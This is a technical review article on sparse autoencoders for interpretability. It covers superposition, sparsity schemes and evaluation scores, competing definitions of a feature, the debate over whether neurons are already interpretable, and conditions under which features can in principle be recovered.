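# How completely and faithfully sparse autoencoders recover the features of neural networks

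## Sparse autoencoders and what they are meant to find

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing the larger network represents, such as the language of a text or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The literature on sparse autoencoders has grown fast. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies from language processing alone.

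### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer has an activation, a list of $d$ numbers that can be treated as a point in $d$-dimensional space. A neuron is a single coordinate of an activation, at a place where the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. One common function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, researchers mostly take activations from the MLP, a block of neurons inside each layer, or from the residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output.

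Some neurons respond to a single property of the input, such as the curve detectors that *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points to in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. Others are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties, so a network can't be understood just by labelling each neuron with one property. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is little reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to track single properties either, because one could rotate all the coordinates, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have a network that computes exactly the same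 thing.

So researchers look for directions instead of coordinates. Call a property of the input that the network represents a feature. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, break it into two claims: when several features are present their directions add up, and the strength of a feature is the length of its contribution. Writing $v_i$ for the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i \ge 0$ for its strength, an activation is then

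$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i .$$

The classic evidence for the linear representation hypothesis comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The features can be complicated functions of the text, but the activation has to be a linear function of the features. Sharkey and colleagues regard the weak version of the hypothesis, which covers some features, as well supported, and the strong version, which covers all of them, as false for at least some networks.

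### Superposition

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, which would seem to cap the number of features at $d$. The cap disappears once the directions may overlap a little. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If one tolerates some small fixed overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $d$. There is also a lower limit, the Welch–Rankin bound: among $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions, some pair must have a cosine similarity of at least $\sqrt{(n-d)/(d(n-1))}$ in absolute value. For ten thousand features in a thousand dimensions that comes to only 0.03, though the bound does not promise that an arrangement this good exists.

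Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by using such overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference: when one feature is active, a reading along a neighbouring direction picks up some of it. Whether superposition is worthwhile despite this interference depends on how often features are active together. Elhage and colleagues showed this with a toy network that compresses a list of feature values $s$ into fewer numbers by multiplying it by a matrix $W$, then rebuilds the list as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W s + b)$. They gave it five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The ReLU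 and a negative bias $b$ together cut small amounts of interference to zero.

Superposition produces polysemantic neurons because a network with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. This argument, together with failed attempts to train networks without polysemantic neurons, persuaded them to leave the network unchanged and decompose its activations after training. It remains an open question how far superposition describes real language models, as opposed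 to being a useful way to think about them.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Decomposing an activation means using its $d$ numbers to recover the strengths of many more than $d$ features. This is impossible in general, because many sets of strengths give the same activation. It becomes possible when few features are active at once, and mathematicians have studied this problem for decades under the names compressed sensing and sparse dictionary learning.

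A sparse autoencoder is a cheap approximate solution. Its encoder maps an activation $x$ to $m$ non-negative numbers, and its decoder maps those back to an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Each of the $m$ hidden units is a latent. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the pattern that latent $i$ detects, and the encoder bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ sets how close the match must be before the latent fires. The function $\sigma$, a ReLU or a variant of it, sets the latents that fall short to zero. Column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $i$ contributes when it fires, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ adds a constant offset, so the latents only have to account for what varies. The full set of columns is the dictionary, and $m$ is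 its width, normally several times $d$ and sometimes hundreds of times. Early papers used "feature" both for these learned units and for whatever the network itself represents. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reserves "latent" for the learned units, a distinction that matters when the question is whether the two match.

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small over billions of activations:

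$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the original activation. The penalty $S$ grows as more latents fire or as they fire more strongly, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up to use fewer latents. If the penalty depends on the size of the latents, the autoencoder could lower it without changing the reconstruction by making every latent tiny and every decoder column huge. Designs with such a penalty usually prevent this by holding the columns at length 1. The loss has no term for whether the latents are meaningful or for how the network later uses the activation.

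Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms for sparse dictionary learning but chose the autoencoder, partly because it scales to very large datasets. They were also concerned about faithfulness, since a powerful iterative solver might recover features that are present in the activations but that the network itself cannot use. The autoencoder's encoder is a single linear map followed by a ReLU, which makes it about as powerful as one of the network's own layers.

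### Five ways to enforce sparsity or order

The designs in common use differ mainly in how they keep the number of active latents down.

The original L1 design uses a ReLU and sets $S$ to the sum of the latents' values, $\|f(x)\|_1$. This is easy to optimise, but it makes the latents' values too small. Suppose one feature of strength $a$ is active and a latent with value $z$ has exactly its direction. The loss $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$ is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, which is $\lambda/2$ below the true strength.

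*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) brought TopK to language models. TopK drops the penalty. Instead, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the others to zero. This fixes the number of active latents in advance and removes the shrinkage, but it uses the same $k$ for simple and complicated inputs.

BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between inputs. During training, it keeps the $n \times k$ largest latent activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so some inputs use more than $k$ latents and others fewer (*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). After training, when there may be no batch, it instead uses a fixed threshold equal to the average, over batches, of the smallest activation kept.

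In the JumpReLU design, each latent has its own learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. The sparsity penalty is based on the number of active latents. Because this number changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so training has to use an approximate one for the thresholds.

Matryoshka autoencoders add an ordering of the latents to one of the other schemes. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) write the loss as a sum over nested groups of latents. The first $m_1$ latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full width. This pushes common, general concepts into the early latents. It is meant to prevent specific latents from displacing general ones, as happens in absorption, where a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over part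 of its role.

### Scoring an autoencoder

Two numbers appear in almost every paper. L0 is the average count of latents that are not zero,

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|f(x)\|_0 ,$$

and explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces,

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}.$$

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the autoencoder does no better than always outputting the average activation. The two scores trade off against each other, so researchers usually plot one against the other and prefer the design with the better curve.

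A good position on that curve is weaker evidence than it seems. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible direction. Its dictionary would have no structure, despite the ideal scores. When the true features are known, as with synthetic data, a more direct test is to find the highest cosine similarity between each feature's direction and any decoder column.

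### Three directions in a plane

A small case shows both why the method can work and where it must fail. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, place three colour features in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another:

$$v_{\text{red}} = (1,\,0), \quad v_{\text{green}} = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad v_{\text{blue}} = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

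Any two of the three directions have a cosine similarity of −1/2, which is as close to perpendicular as three directions in a plane can all be. Neither coordinate represents a single colour. The first, for example, is non-zero for all three colours.

Suppose only one colour is active at a time, and an autoencoder has three latents whose encoder rows and decoder columns are these same three vectors, with ReLU and no biases. For red at strength $a$, the activation is $(a, 0)$. Its dot products with the encoder rows are $a$, $-a/2$ and $-a/2$. ReLU turns these into $a$, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns $a\,v_{\text{red}}$, which is the original activation. By symmetry, green and blue work the same way. Explained variance is 1, L0 is 1, and each feature has a latent with cosine similarity 1.

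An alternative dictionary has four latents that point along the axes: right, left, up and down. It also reconstructs every activation perfectly, so both dictionaries have the same explained variance. But it needs two latents for green and two for blue, so its L0 is 5/3 when the colours are equally common. In this example, only the demand for sparsity favours the true directions.

Let all three colours be active at once, at equal strength $a$:

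$$a\left(1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12,\;\; 0 + \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} - \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right) = (0,\,0).$$

The activation is the same as it would be with no colour present. All three latents are zero, and a better encoder would not help, because the activation does not contain the information. The same cancellation causes less obvious errors in other mixtures. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a dark red, with strengths (1/3, 0, 0), and a salmon, with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3), have the same activation. The L1 penalty is 1/3 for the first description and 7/3 for the second, so an autoencoder trained with it will favour dark red. If the input was salmon, the reconstruction can still be perfect while the list of active features is wrong.

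When at most two colours are active, the activation uniquely determines the strengths, but the simple encoder above can still miss an active colour. For example, if red has strength 1 and green has strength 0.4, the green latent's dot product is $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$, which ReLU sets to zero.

### From toy models to large language models

Sparse dictionary learning goes back at least to work by Bruno Olshausen and David Field in 1997. Its use on language models grew quickly after September 2022, when Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy networks and named dictionary learning as one possible way to undo it. A year later, two groups reported results on language models within weeks of each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) deals mainly with the residual streams of two small open models,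 Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail.

It was still unclear whether these results would carry over to models that people use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (May 2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Roughly 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired over ten million tokens. The following month, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported a 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4 with only 7%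 of its latents dead.

Outside researchers could not run their own experiments on either of those models. In August 2024, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind made such experiments possible on the open Gemma 2 models by releasing Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total. The autoencoders cover every layer of the two smaller models and selected layers of the largest, and training them took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a successor on 19 December 2025. It provides JumpReLU autoencoders for all layers of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, along with transcoders, a related tool that predicts a component's output from its input (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*).

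### What the scores leave open

Cunningham and colleagues stated the goal precisely in 2023: for every feature of the network, the dictionary should contain a direction approximately equal to it. None of the figures from the scaling work measures that. A dictionary that explains 65% of the variance on Claude 3 Sonnet could contain most of the model's features or only a small fraction of them, and an experiment suggests that a small fraction is a realistic possibility. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features common and many rare. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features.

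The 2023 goal is also one-sided, because it requires every feature to have a latent but does not require every latent to correspond to a feature, or the right latents to fire on a given input. A dictionary could meet it and still describe a salmon activation as dark red. Lamsiyah and colleagues accordingly treat recovering a known structure and identifying the computations the network uses as different outcomes, with separate tests for each.

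That leaves two questions to ask of any sparse autoencoder. Does it find every feature? And is what it finds true to the network?

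## What counts as a feature

Completeness is the share of a network's features that some latent matches. To calculate it, researchers need to know how many features the network has, but they have no agreed way to count them. Sharkey and colleagues rank what a feature is among the field's biggest open questions, though they think research can make progress while the concept is still confused.

A feature is something the network represents, but "represents" can mean at least four things, which lead to different feature counts for the same network.

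### Four definitions

Under the loosest definition, a feature is a concept that people can name and a probe can detect. A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, that researchers train on labelled activations to detect one chosen property, such as whether a text is in French.

A feature could instead be a variable that generated the data. Someone who makes synthetic data chooses the variables, draws a value for each and computes the activation from those values, so the list of features is complete. Ordinary text has generating variables too, such as the writer's topic, native language and mood, but nobody can list them all, and a network may represent only some of them.

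A researcher who wants to explain a network's behaviour will care more about the directions that its later computation uses. To test whether a direction is used, the researcher can change the activation along it, run the remaining layers and see whether the output changes as predicted. This test excludes information that the later layers don't use, but it doesn't determine how many features there are. If later layers respond to changes along $v_1$ and along $v_2$, they will normally also respond to changes along $v_1 + v_2$ and most other combinations of the two. Deciding which of these directions are features requires a further rule.

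The shortest exact description of the activations supplies one such rule. Let $D$ be a dictionary and $X$ a dataset of activations, rounded to a fixed precision. The total cost in bits is

$$\text{bits}(D) + \sum_{x \in X} \text{bits}(x \mid D),$$

where the first term covers writing down the dictionary. The second covers stating, for each activation, which entries are active, how strongly, and whatever error remains. The features are then the entries of the dictionary with the smallest total. Take the three colours of the last section, one active at a time, with 8 bits for each strength. Naming one of three colours takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits, so an activation costs about 9.6 bits. The two raw coordinates cost 16 bits, and the dictionary that points right, left, up and down costs 16.7 on average. Sharkey and colleagues mention description length as a possibly better training target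 than sparsity.

Under a description-length definition, the number of features depends on how much data there is. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, storing one more dictionary entry takes about 33,000 bits at 8 bits per number. Suppose the entry lets one latent replace three wherever some feature occurs. In a dictionary of a million latents, that saves about 56 bits per occurrence, so the entry shortens the total description only if the feature occurs at least 600 times or so. With more text, rarer features qualify and the count rises.

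### Readable but unused, used but nameless

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found with a then-standard analysis that parts of its brain predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons being made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) collects similar false positives from AI research, where probes and sparse autoencoders both give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A probe can detect a concept in such a network because random layers still pass on a good deal of information about the input, but an untrained network can't have learned to use that concept.

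A concept that a probe can read but the network does not use is a feature if readability is enough. It may well be a generating variable too, but it is not a direction the network uses. It also may not belong in the shortest description. If a dictionary already has entries for Saturday and Sunday, a probe can read "weekend" as their sum, and a separate entry may not make the description any shorter.

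The opposite case comes from arithmetic. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. It did not carry digits. It represented each number by waves, $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, with a few frequencies $w = 2\pi k/p$, and combined them through the identity

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

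Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. A list of nameable concepts written beforehand would have omitted the features the strategy used, and a dictionary could have scored 100% against the list while missing all of them. Such a list might also miss function vectors, which are directions that make a language model carry out a task, such as giving opposites. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that some function vectors steer a model without decoding into any recognisable token.

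### Days of the week on a circle

So far each feature has been a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argue that some features need more than one dimension. They define a feature as a function $f$ from some subset of inputs to a space of $d_f$ dimensions. Any two ordinary features make a two-dimensional one if you stack them, so the definition needs a test for whether the dimensions belong together. A feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift its space so that it splits into parts $a$ and $b$ in either of two ways. The parts may be statistically independent, $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, as latitude and longitude might be. Or the feature may be a mixture of cases that never occur together, one of which needs fewer dimensions, as with breeds of dog. A feature that allows neither split is irreducible. Activations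 are then sums of irreducible features,

$$x = \sum_i V_i f_i ,$$

where each $V_i$ is a matrix whose columns span the feature's own small subspace, and the subspaces are nearly perpendicular to one another.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for such features. Representing a circle with two latents would require both to be active at nearly every point. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the autoencoder tends to learn many latents spread around the plane, with directions that have high cosine similarity. To recover the feature, the researchers clustered the latents by similarity, reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time and inspected the resulting points. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. Interventions showed that Mistral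 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to work out, for example, which day is two days after Monday. Engels and colleagues also reported that early hours move a day's representation towards the previous day and late hours move it towards the next, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously.

That last claim has not held up well. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each day, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages and moved the activation at layer 2 around it in equal steps. The response at layer 28 hardly changed near a day and changed fast between days. They also measured the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the later activation with respect to the earlier one. Its size had seven minima, one per day, which stretched outward from the ring like spokes. Almost all the variation between clock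 hours (99.8%) was outside the plane of the days. Within the plane, an hour shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Moving the activation along the ring barely altered the hour the model predicted. The space between the days stayed empty in a test on nearly 50,000 web excerpts. The pattern was less uniform in GPT-2 XL.

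The reducibility test could hardly have distinguished a smooth ring from seven separate clusters. For the mixture condition, Engels and colleagues measure the largest share of data points that fit into a thin band around some line. With their band width, a perfectly smooth ring would score about 22%, and data concentrated at exactly seven positions on the ring would score 29%.

The number of features in the day of the week depends on what counts as a feature. People have seven names for the days, plus one for the category. A single variable with seven values generates the data, and the network does calendar arithmetic in a two-dimensional plane. The shortest description might have seven entries if only seven points ever occur, or two if activations fill the ring. A dictionary with one good latent per day would match the seven names but omit the order of the days around the circle, which is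 necessary for the network's calendar arithmetic. Finding a circle doesn't settle the question either, since Gupta and colleagues cite work in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but computes the answer without using it.

### Manifolds and sums of shapes

A feature manifold is a curve or surface in activation space on which each position represents a value. Researchers have reported helices for numbers and maps of places and times, and the intermediate values of such quantities may be real. Suppose a feature fills a whole circle and an autoencoder covers it with $n$ evenly spaced latents, one active at a time. A point on the circle can be up to $180/n$ degrees from the nearest latent, which leaves up to a fraction $\sin^2(180°/n)$ of its squared length unexplained. This maximum is 19% for seven latents and 0.4% for fifty. Extra latents always lower the error, so the number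 of latents that cover a manifold reflects the width of the dictionary and does not indicate how many features the network has.

Some representations don't fit the view that features are directions. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Róbert Csordás and colleagues on small recurrent networks that had learned to repeat a sequence. The networks encoded a token's position in the sequence in the length of its vector, so the same direction carried different information at different lengths. Length therefore couldn't also indicate how strongly a feature was present.

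Fel and colleagues propose a more general alternative in *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the image model DINO. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of certain vectors, with weights that are never negative and sum to one, so its output lies inside the polytope with those vectors as corners. The outputs of the heads are then added together. Fel and colleagues therefore suggest that activations form a Minkowski sum, which is the set of all sums of one point from each of several shapes. For example, an activation might combine a point near "rabbit" among the animals, a point near "brown" among the colours and a point near "fluffy" among the textures. In this account, a concept is a region around a corner, and moving towards "rabbit" always means moving away from the other animals.

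Counting features is even harder on this view. A regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles and also of three line segments, so one can't tell from its outline alone whether it comes from two features with three landmarks each or three features with two. Fel and colleagues report some empirical signs of this geometry, but it is not yet known whether language models share it.

### Are neurons already the right units?

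Deciding what counts as a feature would be easier if a network's own neurons were good enough units, because neurons are easy to count. The case against using neurons rested on polysemanticity, but superposition is only one possible cause of polysemanticity, and according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. An autoencoder's success doesn't prove superposition either, because dictionary learning can recover interpretable features without it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

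Earlier research had suggested that individual neurons might serve as features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) described early layers that represented features with combinations of neurons, but also middle layers with neurons that seemed dedicated to one feature. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons gave as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders did.

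The dispute became heated in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped find the best-known example of superposition, a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The essay calls that interpretation a mistake, because nothing later in the network reads the combination. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural fixes, at the same size and on the same data, the share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost zero to 99–100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes stayed legible. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of cars, whereas superposition would predict neurons that combine unrelated concepts.

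For language models, the essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that count each sign of a neuron's activation, or "pole", separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how weak activations are treated and on what one views as "one thing". One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Deciding whether that is one job or three raises the problem of nameable concepts again.

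The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, a judge model could tell text that fires the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because random text rarely touches on the neuron's subject. In a harder test, simulating the neuron token by token from its description undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing it, though only in the range where it fires strongly. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

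Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at neurons' outputs instead of what makes them fire. An MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so it looks polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. Making a model forget a fact usually required switching off many neurons, but those neurons mostly stood for related concepts.

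The 1% figure describes what neurons contribute, so it doesn't address the old observation that some neurons fire on unrelated inputs. Looking at contributions is closer to the definition of a feature as something later computation uses. The figure also depends on the J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read the output vectors. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many token positions, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. A second concept that the lens failed to pick up could go uncounted.

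Others doubted that the sparsity result generalises. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The share fell with model size. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent neatness came from the router, which groups similar tokens before they reach the neurons. The group has not run that check on the model Goodfire used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a discussion forum post by testingthewaters (2026), asked whether the findings would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, since much of the purpose of interpretability is to understand unexpected behaviour.

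### Neurons and the residual stream

Even if the neuron results are right, they concern only one part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a typical transformer that is near its full capacity to compress features in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gain. Compression is also more necessary in the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons across 32 layers write into a stream of 4,096 dimensions, which is over a hundred neurons per dimension. Many of those neurons may write much the same thing, so the number of neurons is not a count of features. Further evidence comes from a method for breaking a network's weights into components, which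 found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. Linsefors presents all this as a current belief, based partly on toy models.

The case for sparse autoencoders on MLP neurons is weaker than it was in 2023. Using the neurons directly requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error, so an autoencoder is useful only if its latents are clearer or fewer of them fire. Autoencoders may still improve on the neurons in these ways. Gemma 3's 286,000 neurons per token average about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers, whereas the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active latents, though their reconstructions were only partial.

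The argument from superposition still largely applies to the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own to treat as features. The vectors that neurons write into the stream provide part of a ready-made dictionary, but token embeddings and attention heads write into it as well. The dispute also leaves out attention itself. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads can be polysemantic too, and that there is no obvious way to decompose a representation spread over several of them.

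### Which claims of completeness make sense

For nameable concepts, a recovery percentage makes sense only against a list fixed in advance. For example, a dictionary might have a latent for 80 of 100 listed concepts. No list can be complete, because people keep learning new concepts, as they did with the waves in modular addition. When a listed concept has no latent, the dictionary may have missed the feature, or the network may never have represented the concept in that form.

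If features are defined as the variables that generate the data, researchers using synthetic data know all of them and can measure the percentage that a sparse autoencoder recovers, such as 9%. No complete list of these variables exists for a trained language model. Even with one, researchers would have to check which of the variables the network had learned.

If features are the directions a network uses, researchers can show that a dictionary is incomplete by replacing the network's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions. If the output gets worse, the reconstructions were missing something useful. The size of the drop in performance measures how much the missing part matters, but not whether it consists of one important feature or many minor ones.

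Choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations yields a definite number of features if the dataset, precision and coding scheme are fixed and only one dictionary reaches the minimum. Theory guarantees a single such dictionary only under strict conditions. Researchers cannot search every dictionary, but they can compare two and determine which describes the activations in fewer bits. The better of the two may still be far from complete.

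Under any of these definitions, a feature with several dimensions should count as recovered if some group of latents spans its subspace and reproduces the positions within it. If each latent counted separately, a dictionary could gain seven points for the days of the week, or fifty for a circle covered by fifty latents, and its completeness score would depend on how finely it divided the feature.

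## When hidden features can be recovered in principle

Suppose the simplest picture of a network is right, so that it has $M$ features, at most $K$ are active on any input, and every activation is exactly the sum $x = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Even then, a sparse autoencoder could fail to recover the features in three ways. First, the activations might fit several dictionaries equally well, in which case no method could identify the true one. Second, they might fit only the true dictionary, but another dictionary might have a lower training loss. Third, the true dictionary might have the lowest loss, but training might not find it, or the encoder might be too simple to compute the coefficients $a_i$ correctly.

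Theorists have proved encouraging results about each of these problems, but from different assumptions, so the results don't add up to one guarantee.

### Sparsity makes the strengths unique

Take first the easier case in which someone already knows the directions and only wants the strengths. Put the directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$, so that $x = Va$. If two lists of strengths $a$ and $a'$ give the same activation, then $V(a-a') = 0$, and $a-a'$ has at most $2K$ non-zero entries. The strengths are therefore unique as long as no $2K$ columns can cancel one another. The restricted isometry property is a sturdier version of this requirement. For some $\delta < 1$ and every $z$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries,

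$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Vz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2 .$$

In words, sparse combinations of the columns roughly keep their length, so they can't even nearly cancel.

Random directions have this property with high probability once $d$ exceeds some constant times $K\log(M/K)$. For a million features with 300 active at once, $K\ln(M/K)$ is about 2,430. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so whether that many features would fit depends on the constant.

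Nobody can check the property directly on a large dictionary, because it concerns every possible set of $2K$ columns. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proposes checking only the sets formed by combining the active latents of two actual inputs. It also proves that the dictionary does not always determine the codes, because for some dictionaries two encoders can be equally accurate while activating different latents.

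The property is sufficient for unique strengths but not necessary. The three colour directions at 120 degrees add up to zero, so they lack it when two colours may be active. The colours' strengths are still unique, because strengths can't be negative.

### Two features that always fire together

When the directions are unknown too, sparsity isn't enough. Let a network have two features with directions $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1)$ that are both active on every input, with varying strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$. Its activations are the points $(a_1, a_2)$. Now imagine a second network whose features point along $w_1 = (1, -1)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1)$, with strengths $a_1$ and $a_1 + a_2$. Its activations are

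$$a_1(1,-1) + (a_1+a_2)(0,1) = (a_1, a_2),$$

which are exactly the same points. Both networks have two active features on every input and no negative strengths. Any method that works from activations must give the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. A billion more inputs of the same kind would not help.

Inputs on which only one feature fires would help distinguish the two dictionaries. The activation $(3, 0)$ needs one latent from the first dictionary and two from the second, so a preference for fewer active latents favours the first. Recovery theorems therefore require features to occur in sufficiently varied combinations, a condition usually called richness.

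### Only one efficient dictionary

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses a strong form of richness. Every set of $K$ features must occur together on some inputs, with strengths varied enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the resulting lists of strengths. With 10,000 features and $K = 10$, there are about $3 \times 10^{33}$ such sets. However, they can occur on any possible inputs, not only those in a training set.

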